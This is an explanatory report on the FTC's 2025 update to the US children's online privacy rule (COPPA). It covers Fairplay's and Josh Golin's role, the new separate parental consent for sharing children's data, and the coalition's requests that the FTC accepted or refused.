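# Josh Golin, Fairplay and the 2025 Update to the US Children's Online Privacy Rule

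## The children's privacy rule, Fairplay and the path to the 2025 update

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) is the US law on collecting personal data online from children under 13. Congress left the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, which wrote the COPPA Rule to put the Act into effect. The rule has applied since April 21, 2000. The FTC amended it in 2013 and did not amend it again until January 2025.

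Fairplay, a nonprofit group that campaigns against marketing to children, took part in the latest revision from its start in 2019. In March 2024 it joined ten other organizations in asking the FTC for a stricter Rule than the agency had proposed. The FTC turned down some of their requests but granted others, including a requirement that companies get separate parental permission before passing a child's data to third parties. Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, welcomed the outcome.

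### What the Rule requires

The Rule applies to operators, the companies that run commercial websites, apps or other online services and collect or keep personal information from their users. Under the amended text, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), a company is also responsible for collection by others that it allows and benefits from, such as when a game studio benefits from letting an advertising network collect information from its players. The Rule does not cover nonprofits that are exempt from the FTC's general consumer protection statute. FTC staff estimate that there are about 6,140 operators and that 94% to 98% of them are small businesses.

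An operator's duties under COPPA depend on its audience. If a service is directed to children, the operator must treat every visitor as a child. For a general-audience service, the duties begin only when the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by weighing its subject matter, its use of animated characters, its music, the age of its models and the advertising on it, along with evidence about who uses the service and whom the company meant to reach.

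A mixed-audience service falls between these two cases because it is directed to children but does not have them as its primary audience. Its operator may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA's protections only to those who identify as under 13. The question must be neutral, with no preset age and no encouragement to answer falsely. Some commenters wanted further checks because a child can still enter the wrong birth year, but the FTC (2025) declined to add any, saying it lacked the evidence to weigh their benefits and burdens.

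"Personal information" includes names and addresses, photographs and recordings of a child, location precise enough to identify a street and town, and persistent identifiers, such as a number in a cookie, that can be used to recognize a user over time and across services. The 2025 amendments added government-issued identifiers and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and faceprints.

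Before collecting such information from a child, an operator must post an online notice of its practices and send the parent a direct notice of what it intends to collect, how it will use the information and to whom it may disclose it. It must then obtain verifiable parental consent through a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. Acceptable methods include a signed form, a card payment that notifies the account holder, a call with trained staff and a check of government identification. An operator that does not disclose the data may use a simpler method, an email or text message with a follow-up confirmation.

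Operators can collect some data from children without a parent's consent. The most commercially important exception is for "support for the internal operations" of a service, which includes keeping the service running, authenticating users, personalizing content and serving contextual advertising. An operator may collect a persistent identifier for these purposes without consent if it collects no other personal information and does not use the identifier for behavioral advertising or to build a profile of an individual. Under the Rule, anyone who receives the data is a third party unless they are an operator of the service or only provide such support.

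After they consent, parents can still review what the operator has collected, have it deleted and refuse any further collection or use. The operator may respond by ending the child's access to the service, which makes refusal harder in practice. However, an operator may not make a game, a prize or another activity conditional on the child's disclosing more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part. The FTC reads this limit as "an outright prohibition" that applies even if a parent has agreed to more, and the Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay (2024) endorsed that reading in their joint comments.

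Operators must also protect the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. Since the 2025 amendments, they must have a written security program and a written retention policy with a timeframe for deletion, and they may not keep a child's data indefinitely. Operators can meet their obligations through a "safe harbor", a self-regulatory program whose guidelines the FTC has approved.

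The FTC cannot extend the Rule to teenagers because the statute sets the age limit, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out when the agency finished the update. Only Congress can change the limit, and a bill called COPPA 2.0 would do so.

### Fairplay and Josh Golin

Fairplay began in 2000 as the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, according to InfluenceWatch's *Fairplay*, and still used that name when the FTC opened its review. It describes itself as "the only organization dedicated to ending marketing to children". Golin joined as an intern in 2003 and succeeded the founder, Susan Linn, as executive director in 2015, according to Fairplay's *Staff* page. His public work is largely speaking to parents, professionals, journalists and policymakers about children's media.

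In the COPPA proceeding, Golin gave Fairplay's view in press statements, while lawyers handled the formal filings. Lawyers from the Institute for Public Representation at Georgetown University Law Center handled the 2019 comments. By 2024 Fairplay had its own counsel on the matter, Haley Hinkle and Brendan Bouffard. Golin's statements are his own, whereas a joint filing contains what all its signatories could agree on.

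### The 2019 review

The FTC may begin a rulemaking by asking the public whether an existing rule still works. If it decides on changes, it publishes the proposed wording and sets a deadline for comments. It must consider those comments, and it issues the final rule with a long statement explaining which suggestions it accepted and which it rejected. The commissioners vote on the final rule, but the official version is the one published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the legal deadlines run from the publication date.

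The FTC opened this rulemaking on July 25, 2019 with its *Request for Public Comment on the Federal Trade Commission's Implementation* (2019). The agency asked in particular about educational technology, voice-enabled devices, and general-audience platforms that host children's content made by others. It held a public workshop on October 7. Golin's organization took part and was openly suspicious of the process. In an appeal to supporters, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (2019) warned that technology companies were already organizing to have COPPA scrapped and urged people to write to the FTC.

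The FTC received more than 175,000 comments. Many were from people who made videos for YouTube, which the agency had just pursued for collecting data from viewers of children's channels.

On December 5, 2019, 31 advocacy groups asked the FTC to use its subpoena power to find out how digital media companies collect and use children's data (Center for Digital Democracy, 2019). Six days later, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and Center for Digital Democracy (2019) filed comments on the Rule itself with 17 other organizations.

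They mainly argued that the Rule was "fundamentally sound" and that the FTC had failed to enforce it. They counted 31 enforcement actions in 20 years, and wrote that these took a long time and that companies treated the penalties as a cost of doing business. They also blamed weak enforcement for the confusion among YouTube's creators, many of whom apparently didn't know that the 2013 amendments had made channel owners strictly liable.

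The groups did suggest amendments, in case the FTC went ahead. They wanted it to narrow the internal-operations exception, which they considered so vague that it invited abuse, and to extend the definition of personal information to biometric data and to facts that companies infer about a child. They asked for a ban on the commercial use of student data. They also wanted detailed rules on two existing statutory duties that they thought the FTC had neglected: to collect no more data than necessary, and to protect the data collected. They opposed letting a general-audience platform argue that some viewers of its children's content were adults, since many children watch on a parent's device and account.

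Golin's own statement was more defensive. In Fairplay's *Advocates’ Statement on Comments Filed with Federal Trade Commission Regarding COPPA Review* (2019), he said the FTC "should not make any changes to COPPA" until it had studied the industry's practices, and added that industry was already mobilizing to weaken the rules. On that view, caution made sense because a review meant to update the Rule could just as easily have loosened it. The FTC did later order studies like those the groups had requested, covering platforms such as TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Golin said he was "extremely pleased" in a statement that the Center for Digital Democracy published.

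### The proposal and the coalition's filing

The FTC took more than four years to move from questions to a proposal. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2024), published on January 11, proposed changes to most provisions of the Rule and gave the public until March 11 to respond. The agency counted 279 unique comments. The 2019 total was much larger, but it was not a count of unique comments, so the difference does not show that interest fell.

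The coalition filed on the last day. Its eleven members were the Center for Digital Democracy, Fairplay, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Berkeley Media Studies Group, Children and Screens, the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Humane Technology, the Eating Disorders Coalition for Research, Policy, & Action, Issue One, the Parents Television and Media Council, and U.S. PIRG. Six of them had also signed the 2019 comments. Katharina Kopp, deputy director of the Center for Digital Democracy, submitted the new filing with Hinkle and Bouffard. It runs nearly 70 pages before its appendices. Its nine parts cover limits on collecting and keeping data, separate consent for disclosure to third parties, trackers and plug-ins, the internal-operations exception, privacy notices, AI chatbots and the actual-knowledge standard, schools, biometric data, and security programs. The appendices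 examine the privacy policies and data practices of services that children use, including TikTok, YouTube Kids, Minecraft and Roblox.

In 2019 the advocates had wanted the FTC to study first and amend the rule later, if at all, but in 2024 they supported many of the proposed changes and pressed the agency to go further, as Fairplay's release *Children’s Advocates Urge the Federal Trade Commission to Enact 21st Century Privacy* (2024) shows. Hinkle spoke for Fairplay in the release, and Kopp spoke for the Center for Digital Democracy.

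### The vote, the freeze and publication

The commissioners approved the amended Rule 5-0 on January 16, 2025, the FTC announced. Lina Khan, the outgoing chair, issued a concurring statement, and so did Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who supported the Rule but objected to some of its details.

Donald Trump took office on January 20 and ordered agencies to send no rule to the Federal Register until a new agency head had reviewed and approved it. This held up the COPPA amendments, which had not yet been published there. The law firm Wilson Elser (2025) told businesses to expect further revisions, a reasonable guess because Ferguson, the new head of the FTC, had put his objections to the amendments in writing.

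The FTC published the amended Rule without the revisions on April 22, 2025, ending what EPIC's *Updated COPPA Rule (Finally) Finalized Today* (2025) called a "nearly 6-year rulemaking process". The Rule took effect on June 23, 2025, and operators had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it, though safe harbor programs had earlier deadlines for some of their duties. The one-year compliance period was a middle course, as one trade association had said that its smaller members would struggle with anything shorter and another business group had wanted up to two years.

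*FTC Finalizes Updates to Children's Privacy Rule…Again* (2025), by the law firm Keller and Heckman, described the differences between the version approved in January and the one published in April as minor. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), judged the texts "substantively identical". A comparison of the two versions of the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* supports this. The sections on parental consent, parents' right of review, limits on collection, security and retention have the same wording in both. Elsewhere the FTC reworded some captions, filled in dates it had left blank and corrected a cross-reference in the safe harbor section. It made some of the stylistic edits after consulting the Office of the Federal Register. None of the points Ferguson had raised led to an amendment, so what commissioners and advocates said about the Rule's main provisions in January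 2025 also applies to the text that operators now have to follow.

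## Separate parental consent for sharing a child's data

The separate consent requirement, which Golin praised, is in § 312.5(a)(2) of the Rule. Before the update, this provision required operators to let parents agree to the collection and use of a child's information without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties. The FTC kept this duty but added an exception for disclosure that is "integral to the website or online service". It also required operators to obtain "separate verifiable parental consent" for any other disclosure.

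The old wording let operators decide how to present the choice, so a company could ask about collection and disclosure together as long as the parent could accept one without the other. Under the amended Rule, a company cannot share a child's data until a parent separately consents to the sharing. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* also describes the exception for integral disclosures as new. The exception is new to the regulation, but the FTC's published guidance already included it.

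The second consent must be verifiable, like the first, and the simpler email and text-message methods are not enough. The FTC worried that, with text messages, a child could supply their own number or pick up a parent's phone.

### The case for a separate choice

The coalition set out its case in a joint filing, Center for Digital Democracy's *In the Matter of COPPA Rule Review* (March 2024). The FTC had described its proposal as "bolstering" the Rule, but the coalition considered it an overdue clarification, because the original 1999 rule already gave parents a separate choice about disclosure.

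The 1999 text promised parents a choice but did not require them to make it in a separate step. Opponents used the same history to argue against the change. The Association of National Advertisers told the FTC that parents could already consent to collection and disclosure separately, so a new duty would only create work for parents. The disagreement was about whether parents had that choice in practice. Kidentify, a commenter that supported the change, said many parents had to either accept full advertising tracking or keep their child off the service.

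The coalition next argued that disclosing a child's data is among the riskiest things a company can do with it, since outsiders can then use it to contact the child or target advertising more precisely. It cited a 2018 study by Reyes and colleagues, who found that most of the popular free children's apps they examined were potentially violating COPPA, mainly through other companies' software kits. It also cited a 2019 Common Sense Media report, which found that about 47% of educational technology services used trackers to collect data for third-party marketing. Both findings were about five years old by then, and the 2018 study did not prove that the apps violated COPPA. Still, the findings suggest that sharing was routine in products made for children.

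The FTC accepted the main point, agreeing that separate consent for disclosures for purposes such as third-party advertising would help parents make "more deliberate and meaningful choices".

### Access for children whose parents refuse

Separate consent gives parents little choice if refusing means losing the service. The coalition therefore asked that children keep their access when parents refuse sharing. It relied on COPPA's existing limit on what operators may require for an activity. For example, a game can run without an advertiser having a child's data.

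The FTC had proposed to write this protection into § 312.5(a)(2), but it removed the words from the final version. It said it wanted to avoid confusion with its position since April 1999 that the provision already stopped operators from making participation depend on consent to disclosure. It said operators' obligations "remain the same". Khan (2025) wrote more bluntly in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding the Final Rule* that if a parent refuses, the operator "may not cut off access to the website or service".

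So the coalition got the protection but not the wording it wanted. A company that reads only § 312.5(a)(2) will not find the ban, and a company fighting a penalty could argue that an agency's explanation carries less legal weight than its regulation. The FTC would have a good reply, because the regulation itself contains the general ban on demanding unnecessary information. The operator's right to end a child's access applies when a parent refuses further collection or use, but not when the parent refuses only sharing.

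### Data clean rooms and trackers

The coalition spent much of its argument on a practice that companies might not describe as disclosure at all. A data clean room is a software environment in which two or more organizations combine their data, usually for advertising. The coalition used the Walt Disney Company as its main example. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Disney gathers data from people who use its services and links it to households and devices in what it calls its Audience Graph.
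2. An advertiser brings its own customer data, or data it has licensed, into the clean room.
3. The software looks for the same people or households in both sets, using a shared identifier such as an email address.
4. The companies can add further details bought from data brokers.
5. The advertiser uses the combined information to choose an audience, place advertisements and measure the results. It can also build a "look-alike" model to find other people who resemble its customers.

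According to the coalition, Disney advertised data on 110 million households and 260 million device IDs, and its clean room with the data company Snowflake gave nearly 140 brands access to hundreds of customer segments. Disney also listed "kids" among its streaming video offerings. But the figures, which came from Disney's marketing and the trade press, cover its whole audience. The coalition did not trace any child's record through the system, so the example shows how children's data could enter it but not how much did.

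The coalition asked the FTC to require separate consent for clean rooms, which providers present as a way to protect privacy but the coalition called "de facto" sharing. It argued that matching requires some form of identifier and that, as with older kinds of sharing, an advertiser can reach a child more precisely by using data that another company collected. It also pointed out that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, had acknowledged that the main purpose of clean rooms was to target the people who appear in both datasets.

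The coalition also asked for a phrase to be restored to the definition of "release", a term the Rule uses to define disclosure. Until 2013 the definition included "any other means of providing personal information to any third party". The coalition wanted those words back because it thought the remaining list (sharing, selling, renting or transferring) described the mailing-list trade of the 1990s.

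The FTC left the definition of disclosure unchanged but agreed with the coalition about the practice. An operator needs separate parental consent to release a child's information to a third party for a non-integral purpose, whether or not the release happens in a clean room. A footnote adds that an operator discloses personal information to an advertiser if it lets the advertiser match the two companies' data using email addresses or persistent identifiers. This is close to what the coalition wanted. Because the regulation defines disclosure as release "in identifiable form", a company might still argue that its partner received only aggregate results, but the footnote makes that argument difficult by treating the matching itself as the disclosure.

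Trackers raised a similar problem, because an advertising plug-in can collect data directly from a child's device without the app's developer sending anything. Companies that do this may themselves be operators under COPPA if they know that the app is for children, but the coalition feared that nobody would take responsibility when such knowledge was hard to prove. It asked the FTC to treat the tracking company as a third party in those cases. The FTC went further, saying that a plug-in company is a third party to a child-directed service even if it is also liable as an operator itself. The service must therefore get separate consent before it lets an advertising plug-in collect a child's data.

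### Disclosures that need no separate consent

The FTC rejected the coalition's argument that parents should consent separately even to integral disclosures, meaning sharing that a service cannot work without. The coalition's main concern was public chat. Making a child's information public counts as disclosure under the Rule, and the coalition associated public forums and virtual worlds with bullying, harassment and sexual predation. It cited the FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, in which a court order required express consent before the company turned on voice and text chat for young users. The coalition said a second consent would act as a "speed bump" for parents and should come with a specific warning about the risks.

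The FTC noted that the coalition and the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy had asked for this, but it kept the exception and did not respond separately on chat. It defined integral disclosures as those "necessary to provide the product or service the consumer is asking for". The wording closely follows a suggestion from Consumer Reports, which cited the example of a game platform passing data to a brand so that the brand's virtual world can load.

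Disclosures made for money or other consideration, for advertising, or to train or develop AI can never count as "integral" to a service. On this point the FTC cited other commenters, including Common Sense Media and a group of state attorneys general. It declined to list disclosures that do count. Google had asked for common examples, such as reports of child abuse material to the authorities, while Epic Games had warned that any definition would be too narrow or too broad. The FTC agreed with Epic and said that the answer depends on the service. Davis Polk told clients that the agency had not defined "integral". The regulation's text contains no definition, but the FTC gave a working test in the explanation published with it.

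Under that test, chat is exempt from separate consent only if it is integral to the service. A messaging app can hardly work without sending messages, but a racing game with a public chat box would have a weaker claim to the exemption. The FTC mentioned the public as a possible recipient of children's data when it described the notice that parents should get before a non-integral disclosure. Where chat is integral, a parent who objects to it can only refuse the whole service, which the coalition had hoped to prevent.

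### Naming recipients and asking fairly

Parents cannot judge a request to share data unless they know who will receive it. The coalition found that current privacy policies did a poor job of telling them. YouTube Kids named no third parties and referred to "affiliates or other trusted businesses or persons", while the app maker Budge Studios referred to "partners" and "affiliates". The coalition wanted operators to name every recipient, grouped into categories the FTC would define, in both the direct notice to parents and the online notice.

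The online notice must give both the names and the categories of third parties, as the coalition had asked, although operators choose the categories. The FTC had proposed requiring names or categories, and it changed the "or" to "and" after comments from the coalition, Common Sense Media and others. *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the online requirement as "identities or categories", which was the proposed version. In the direct notice, operators may use either. The FTC wanted that notice to stay short, and it thought a category could mean more to parents than the name of an unfamiliar advertising company. Categories must be "meaningful and specific", and the direct notice can link to the fuller list online.

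The coalition also wanted operators to state which data would go to which recipient and for what purpose. The FTC required operators to state the purposes but did not require an item-by-item breakdown in either notice. It said that a third party would violate the Rule by using a child's data for an undisclosed purpose. This partly meets the coalition's request to hold recipients to the purpose the parent had agreed to.

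Advertising groups had opposed naming recipients in any form. Privacy for America, an advertising industry coalition, said that it would lengthen notices and expose commercially sensitive relationships, and others pointed out that the companies involved change often. In response to the last concern, the FTC said it would probably not require new consent when an operator adds a recipient in a category it has already disclosed. The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026) states this more loosely, saying that simply adding a third party never requires new consent. A toy company that followed that advice could breach the rule by adding its first data broker, since that would be a new category of recipient.

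The coalition asked for a separate action for each type of consent and an explicit ban on "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people toward a particular answer. Consumer Reports, the California Privacy Protection Agency and the conservative Heritage Foundation raised similar concerns. The FTC did not add a ban to the regulation, but it said that consent flows that "mislead, manipulate, or coerce parents" would not count as consent. Consent to sharing must be freely given, informed and specific, and the parent must express it through a separate action from consent to collection and use, so a single "accept all" button would not be enough.

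### Objections to a second consent

Some of the opposition came from outside the advertising industry. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thought the requirement was redundant because the Rule already barred operators from demanding unnecessary data. It also said that companies were struggling with the existing consent process. The FTC did not rebut these objections point by point, but its implicit answer is that the ban protects a child only if the parent refuses to share the data, and a separate consent request helps the parent notice that they can refuse.

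Consent fatigue is a more serious worry. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy group, warned that repeated requests could lead to "reflexive box ticking" and might make parents enter the same details twice in quick succession. Google, The Toy Association and the American Association of Advertising Agencies also objected to the burden. Some companies that disliked the proposal suggested avoiding the problem by putting both decisions in one process with a separate checkbox. Epic Games, which supported separate consent, asked for much the same.

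The FTC largely agreed with them. An operator may ask about sharing during the initial consent process, or wait until the child tries to use a feature that involves it, as long as it then gives the parent a new notice. The FTC also made card verification easier by dropping the requirement that the operator charge the card. One safe harbor program, PRIVO, had said that parents chose the card method at most 11% of the time, even when they knew they would get the money back.

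These changes reduce the work but do not rule out careless clicking, and putting the two questions side by side may encourage it. The default limits the damage, because a tired parent who skips the question about sharing has refused it, and the child can carry on playing. Advertisers benefit from fatigue only if parents tick the box without reading, so the requirement depends heavily on the ban on manipulative design.

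Privacy for America also said that separate consent would hinder useful work beyond advertising, such as independent research. The FTC did not respond directly. Researchers can still receive children's identifiable data if parents agree, but a study is rarely necessary to provide a game or an app, so sharing data for one would seldom qualify as integral. Some parents will refuse or never answer, and those who agree may differ from the rest, which could bias a study's results. The objection has some merit, though Privacy for America's members had more at stake in advertising than in research.

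### An illustrative case

This example applies the FTC's explanation to a fictional children's racing game that shares data with three fictional companies.

| Recipient | What it receives | Separate consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming platform | Player ID and parental-control settings, needed to load the game | No |
| Advertising network | Device identifier, for targeted advertising | Yes |
| Data broker | Email address and playing history, in return for payment | Yes |

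Suppose a parent agrees to the collection and use of the data but not to sharing it. The game can still send the platform what it needs, though both notices must mention the platform. The developer must keep the advertising network from collecting the child's identifier for targeting and must not send anything to the broker. The developer cannot lock the child out or withhold part of the game as a penalty. It can still show contextual advertisements, which are based on the game's content, because the Rule treats these as support for internal operations.

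Whether the developer needs separate consent to share data with the platform depends on how the platform will use the data, as well as on who the platform is. If the platform also wanted the player ID for its own advertising, the developer would need separate consent for that use. The developer would also need separate consent to let a toy brand match the email addresses in a clean room, even if the addresses stayed on the developer's own servers.

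The FTC said that consent must be specific but did not say whether one checkbox could cover both the advertising network and the broker. The coalition would probably want two checkboxes, since it objected to "lumping" recipients and purposes together.

### Guidance and enforcement since April 2026

Mondaq's *COPPA's amended rule is now in full effect* warns operators that a single consent no longer covers both collection and disclosure, and that penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. In late November, *US children's privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent to use* (Nordqvist, 2026) still described the requirement as in force.

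The advertising market shows some signs of adapting. EMARKETER's *As COPPA tightens children's data rules, marketers turn to context* (2026) reported a move toward contextual advertising, which needs no separate consent. In May, according to Rijo, Google gave publishers a single signal for age treatment in place of the two they had used to mark advertising requests involving children or minors. Neither development shows that operators are asking parents properly. A company can stop targeting children without changing its consent form, and Google's signal also has a setting for teenagers, whom COPPA does not cover.

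The FTC's main COPPA guidance of 2026 concerned age verification rather than data sharing. *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (Barlow, 2026) explained that the agency would not take action over data collected only to check a user's age if companies met several conditions. The agency also planned another review of the Rule to address age verification. The law firm McDermott expects further amendments. Its *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement* suggested, based on Ferguson's concurring statement, that the FTC might reconsider the need for parental consent when a company shares data with a new third party.

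No enforcement case about separate consent appears to have surfaced yet. In the year's largest COPPA case, TikTok agreed in August to pay $400 million over claims that it had let children under 13 bypass a restricted "Kids Mode", according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026). That case involved older conduct, and the government had sued in August 2024, before the FTC finalized the amendments. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that a month after the deal, a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have vacated an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC. State attorneys general can also enforce the Rule, so the first case on separate consent could come from them rather than the FTC.

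## Golin's assessment and the requests the FTC refused

Golin welcomed the amended Rule in two statements, three months apart. He made the first on January 16, 2025, the day the commissioners voted, in a press release that gives the wrong year (Fairplay, 2024). He said the Rule offered "critical new protections" and should be a "wake-up call" to an industry that far too often collected and used children's data deceptively. He was pleased that the FTC had adopted "several" of the coalition's recommendations, including separate parental consent for sharing data, limits on how long companies keep it, and a definition of personal information that includes biometrics.

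His second statement, which Fairplay (2025) issued on April 21, the day before the Rule's publication, largely repeated the first. He also credited Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, with moving the Rule forward. The credit was fair, since Ferguson could have used the freeze to reopen it.

Golin asked Congress for further protections in both statements. In January he asked for an update to COPPA that would ban targeted advertising to minors and extend privacy protections to teenagers. In April he named two bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0. He did not mention AI training in either statement, even though the FTC had decided that sharing a child's data for that purpose always needs separate consent. He also did not mention anything the FTC had refused, but a press statement welcoming a rule is an unlikely place for complaints about it.

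The January release also summarizes the main changes, but less precisely than the Rule states them. Fairplay wrote that companies would need a separate notice and consent for "any data being shared with third parties". It did not mention the exemption for integral disclosures or the option of asking for both consents in one process. Fairplay also wrote that the old system forced parents to consent to unnecessary sharing, although the coalition had told the FTC that parents already had the right to refuse it.

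The coalition had asked for much more than the three measures Golin praised. The requests below come from its March 2024 filing, which Fairplay signed. Golin did not raise them in either statement.

### Data derived from biometrics

The FTC had proposed to treat biometric identifiers as personal information, along with "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". In a filing submitted by the Center for Digital Democracy, the coalition asked for wording that would clearly cover anything companies infer from a child's body or behavior, including age, race, emotional state and psychological profile. Companies can profit from such inferences even if they never learn the child's name. The coalition's examples included Smart Eye, which uses computer vision to tell marketers whether viewers find an advertisement funny. It also said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had sorted users by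 race, gender and age to recommend content.

The FTC instead deleted the phrase about derived data because it might cover data that cannot currently be used to identify and contact a specific person. COPPA lets the agency add an identifier to the definition only if the identifier makes such contact possible. A guess that a child is bored, for example, does not. kidSAFE, a safe harbor program, had asked whether the phrase would cover motion tracking in a virtual reality game or software that assesses a child's pronunciation of a word. The FTC replaced the phrase with voiceprints, gait patterns, facial templates and faceprints, which companies derive from recordings and images but which identify people.

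The coalition may have lost less than it seems. Under another clause of the definition, information about a child counts as personal information if the operator collects it online from the child and combines it with an identifier. Industry groups asked the FTC to confirm that this clause does not cover inferences. The agency kept the wording and excluded only inferences drawn from sources other than the child. A mood score that a company calculates from a child's webcam and stores with the child's account might count, though the FTC did not say so. The company would need consent for the video in any case.

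The coalition mostly got its way on exceptions. Google and several trade groups wanted one for biometric data that companies delete promptly, such as after an age check. The coalition warned that companies might delete very little and remain able to use the data for other purposes. The FTC refused the exception because the data is sensitive and could be breached even during brief storage. It also rejected an industry proposal to cover only biometric identifiers that a company actually uses to recognize people, since companies could then stockpile the data for later. It did create an exception for voice recordings that an operator uses only to answer a child's request and then deletes immediately.

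### Prompts that keep children online

The FTC and the coalition initially agreed on limiting the use of children's data to "encourage or prompt use" of a service. The agency proposed two such limits but dropped each for a different reason.

One proposed restriction would have stopped operators from prompting children to return to a service by using persistent identifiers collected under the internal-operations exception. The FTC decided that the wording was too broad and would block helpful prompts as well as harmful ones. Commenters had given many examples of helpful prompts, such as homework reminders and alerts that it is a player's turn in a chess game.

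The other restriction concerned an exception that lets an operator use a child's and a parent's contact details to respond more than once to the child's request. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that, under the statute, the FTC's regulations "shall" permit this if parents receive notice and can opt out. The agency found this argument persuasive, along with some of the objections that such a broad restriction would violate the First Amendment.

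The coalition had wanted the FTC to go further and exclude all personalization that the company controls from the internal-operations exception. A child could still choose an avatar and have the game remember it, but a company could not use the exception to run a feed of algorithmic recommendations. The coalition was especially concerned about "variable rewards", which it defined as content or virtual items that:

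- children receive merely for scrolling, tapping or logging in;
- vary unpredictably in type, amount or timing; and
- generally increase with the time a child spends on the service.

It cited a lawsuit alleging that TikTok sometimes holds back a video it knows a user will like until just before it expects the user to leave. A group of state attorneys general also wanted to limit the exception to choices that users make themselves. The FTC sided with commenters who said that this distinction was unclear, that drawing it might exceed the agency's powers or violate the First Amendment, and that personalization by companies can help children learn.

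The agency also declined to regulate other engagement techniques, saying the suggestions it had received were few, varied and general. That is a weak answer, because the coalition's definition of variable rewards was specific enough to exclude the chess game. A better objection is that COPPA governs personal information. A game can give out random prizes without any information about the child, so the FTC probably could not use COPPA to stop it.

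The FTC said it remained "deeply concerned" about techniques that prolong children's time online, and that it might use its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. That power applies whether or not a company uses personal data, but to use it the FTC has to bring cases against individual companies.

### Advertising without parental consent

The internal-operations exception also covers two advertising practices that the coalition wanted to remove from it. One is attribution, which means working out which advertisement led someone to buy a product or install an app. The Center for Digital Democracy and its partners argued that attribution now inevitably involves profiling, citing Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+, which use machine learning to target advertising campaigns.

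The FTC said in its 2024 proposal that the exception covered attribution, and it referred back to that position in a footnote to the final Rule. But the exception does not allow operators to profile individuals, so it does not cover attribution if the coalition is right that attribution always involves profiling. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the technology works, which outsiders cannot easily check.

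The second practice is contextual advertising. The coalition reasoned that choosing an advertisement to match the words and images on a page does not require an identifier to recognize the visitor. It also showed that companies had applied the term much more broadly. Uber, for example, called advertisements based on a rider's destination "contextual."

The coalition proposed defining contextual advertising as marketing based only on keywords in the content. Advertising would count as behavioral if it relied on a minor's personal information, data about similar minors, psychological or other profiling, or a device identifier.

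The FTC left its treatment of contextual advertising unchanged and gave little explanation, though it said a new notice requirement would help it monitor how operators use the exception. Operators must now state in their online notice, in general terms, which internal operations they collect persistent identifiers for and how they prevent other uses. The coalition supported this requirement but wanted a stated purpose for each identifier.

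Many commenters had defended contextual advertising because it pays for free children's content and is especially important to small developers. This is a good reason to allow it, but does not show that it requires persistent identifiers. Whether it does has become more important since the amendments, if EMARKETER is right that marketers are turning to contextual advertising because of COPPA.

### Schools and itemized notices

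The FTC had proposed to add to the Rule its existing policy that schools can authorize the use of educational technology in place of parents. The coalition did not oppose this but wanted strict conditions. Companies would be able to use a student's data to improve only the product that had collected it, and could not use it to maximize engagement. Schools would have to tell parents about each authorization and keep a central list, divided by grade.

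The coalition cited a 2022 analysis of 100 school districts, which found that students used a median of 72 apps during the school year. Another 2022 analysis found that 96% of the school platforms it examined shared data with third parties. The FTC's proposal included a notice about school authorization on the company's own website, but the coalition pointed out that parents wouldn't think to look there unless they already knew their child used the product.

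The FTC adopted neither its own proposal nor the coalition's conditions. The Department of Education had affirmed in fall 2024 that it intended to amend its regulations on student records, and the FTC did not want to create a conflict. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. The FTC had only postponed the decision, so the coalition could make the same requests again, but for now the Rule gives parents no new way to find out which products a school has authorized.

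The FTC rejected the request for notices that tie each type of data to a purpose. The Center for Digital Democracy and its partners had argued that, without this link, nobody outside a company can tell whether it collects more than it needs. They cited the privacy policies of TikTok and Minecraft's owner, Microsoft, as examples. The agency agreed that an itemized notice would sometimes help parents most, but it thought the detail would be superfluous in other cases and wanted the direct notice to stay clear and concise.

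This reasoning works better for the direct notice than for the online one. The coalition considered notices more useful for checking companies' compliance than for informing parents, and advocates and regulators can cope with a long table. The FTC relied partly on accountability when it required operators to list both the names and the categories of recipients in the online notice, and it could have done the same here.

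### Kopp's and Ferguson's verdicts

Kopp, who had submitted the coalition's filing, was more reserved than Golin. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Statement on the Federal Trade Commission’s Amendments to the Children’s Online Privacy* (2025), Kopp called the Rule a "small but significant step" and said that targeted advertising still threatened children daily. Kopp urged the FTC's incoming leaders to enforce the Rule vigorously, and called on Congress to pass further privacy protections and prohibit harmful uses of AI. The statement lists among the key updates the ban on requiring consent to data sharing as a condition of access, although the FTC did not regard this ban as new.

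*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) contains the most detailed criticism from inside the agency. Ferguson voted for the Rule because it improved children's privacy and had begun as a bipartisan effort, but he saw three serious problems and blamed them on the outgoing administration's haste.

Ferguson's first objection was about changes in which companies receive children's data. He supported naming these companies to parents, but operators must obtain new consent when they make a material change to their practices, and he feared that every new recipient would count as one. Operators might then stay with their current suppliers to avoid asking parents again, which would hurt competition. He cited a study in which 23% to 45% of parents did not respond to consent requests even after reminders. That study concerned a survey in schools, so it does not show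 how many customers an app would lose.

Ferguson dismissed statements such as the FTC's assurance about new recipients in categories already disclosed as "unenforceable predictions" and wanted the exemption in the Rule itself. The coalition has reason to share his concern, because the Rule's text also lacks the explicit protection for children's access.

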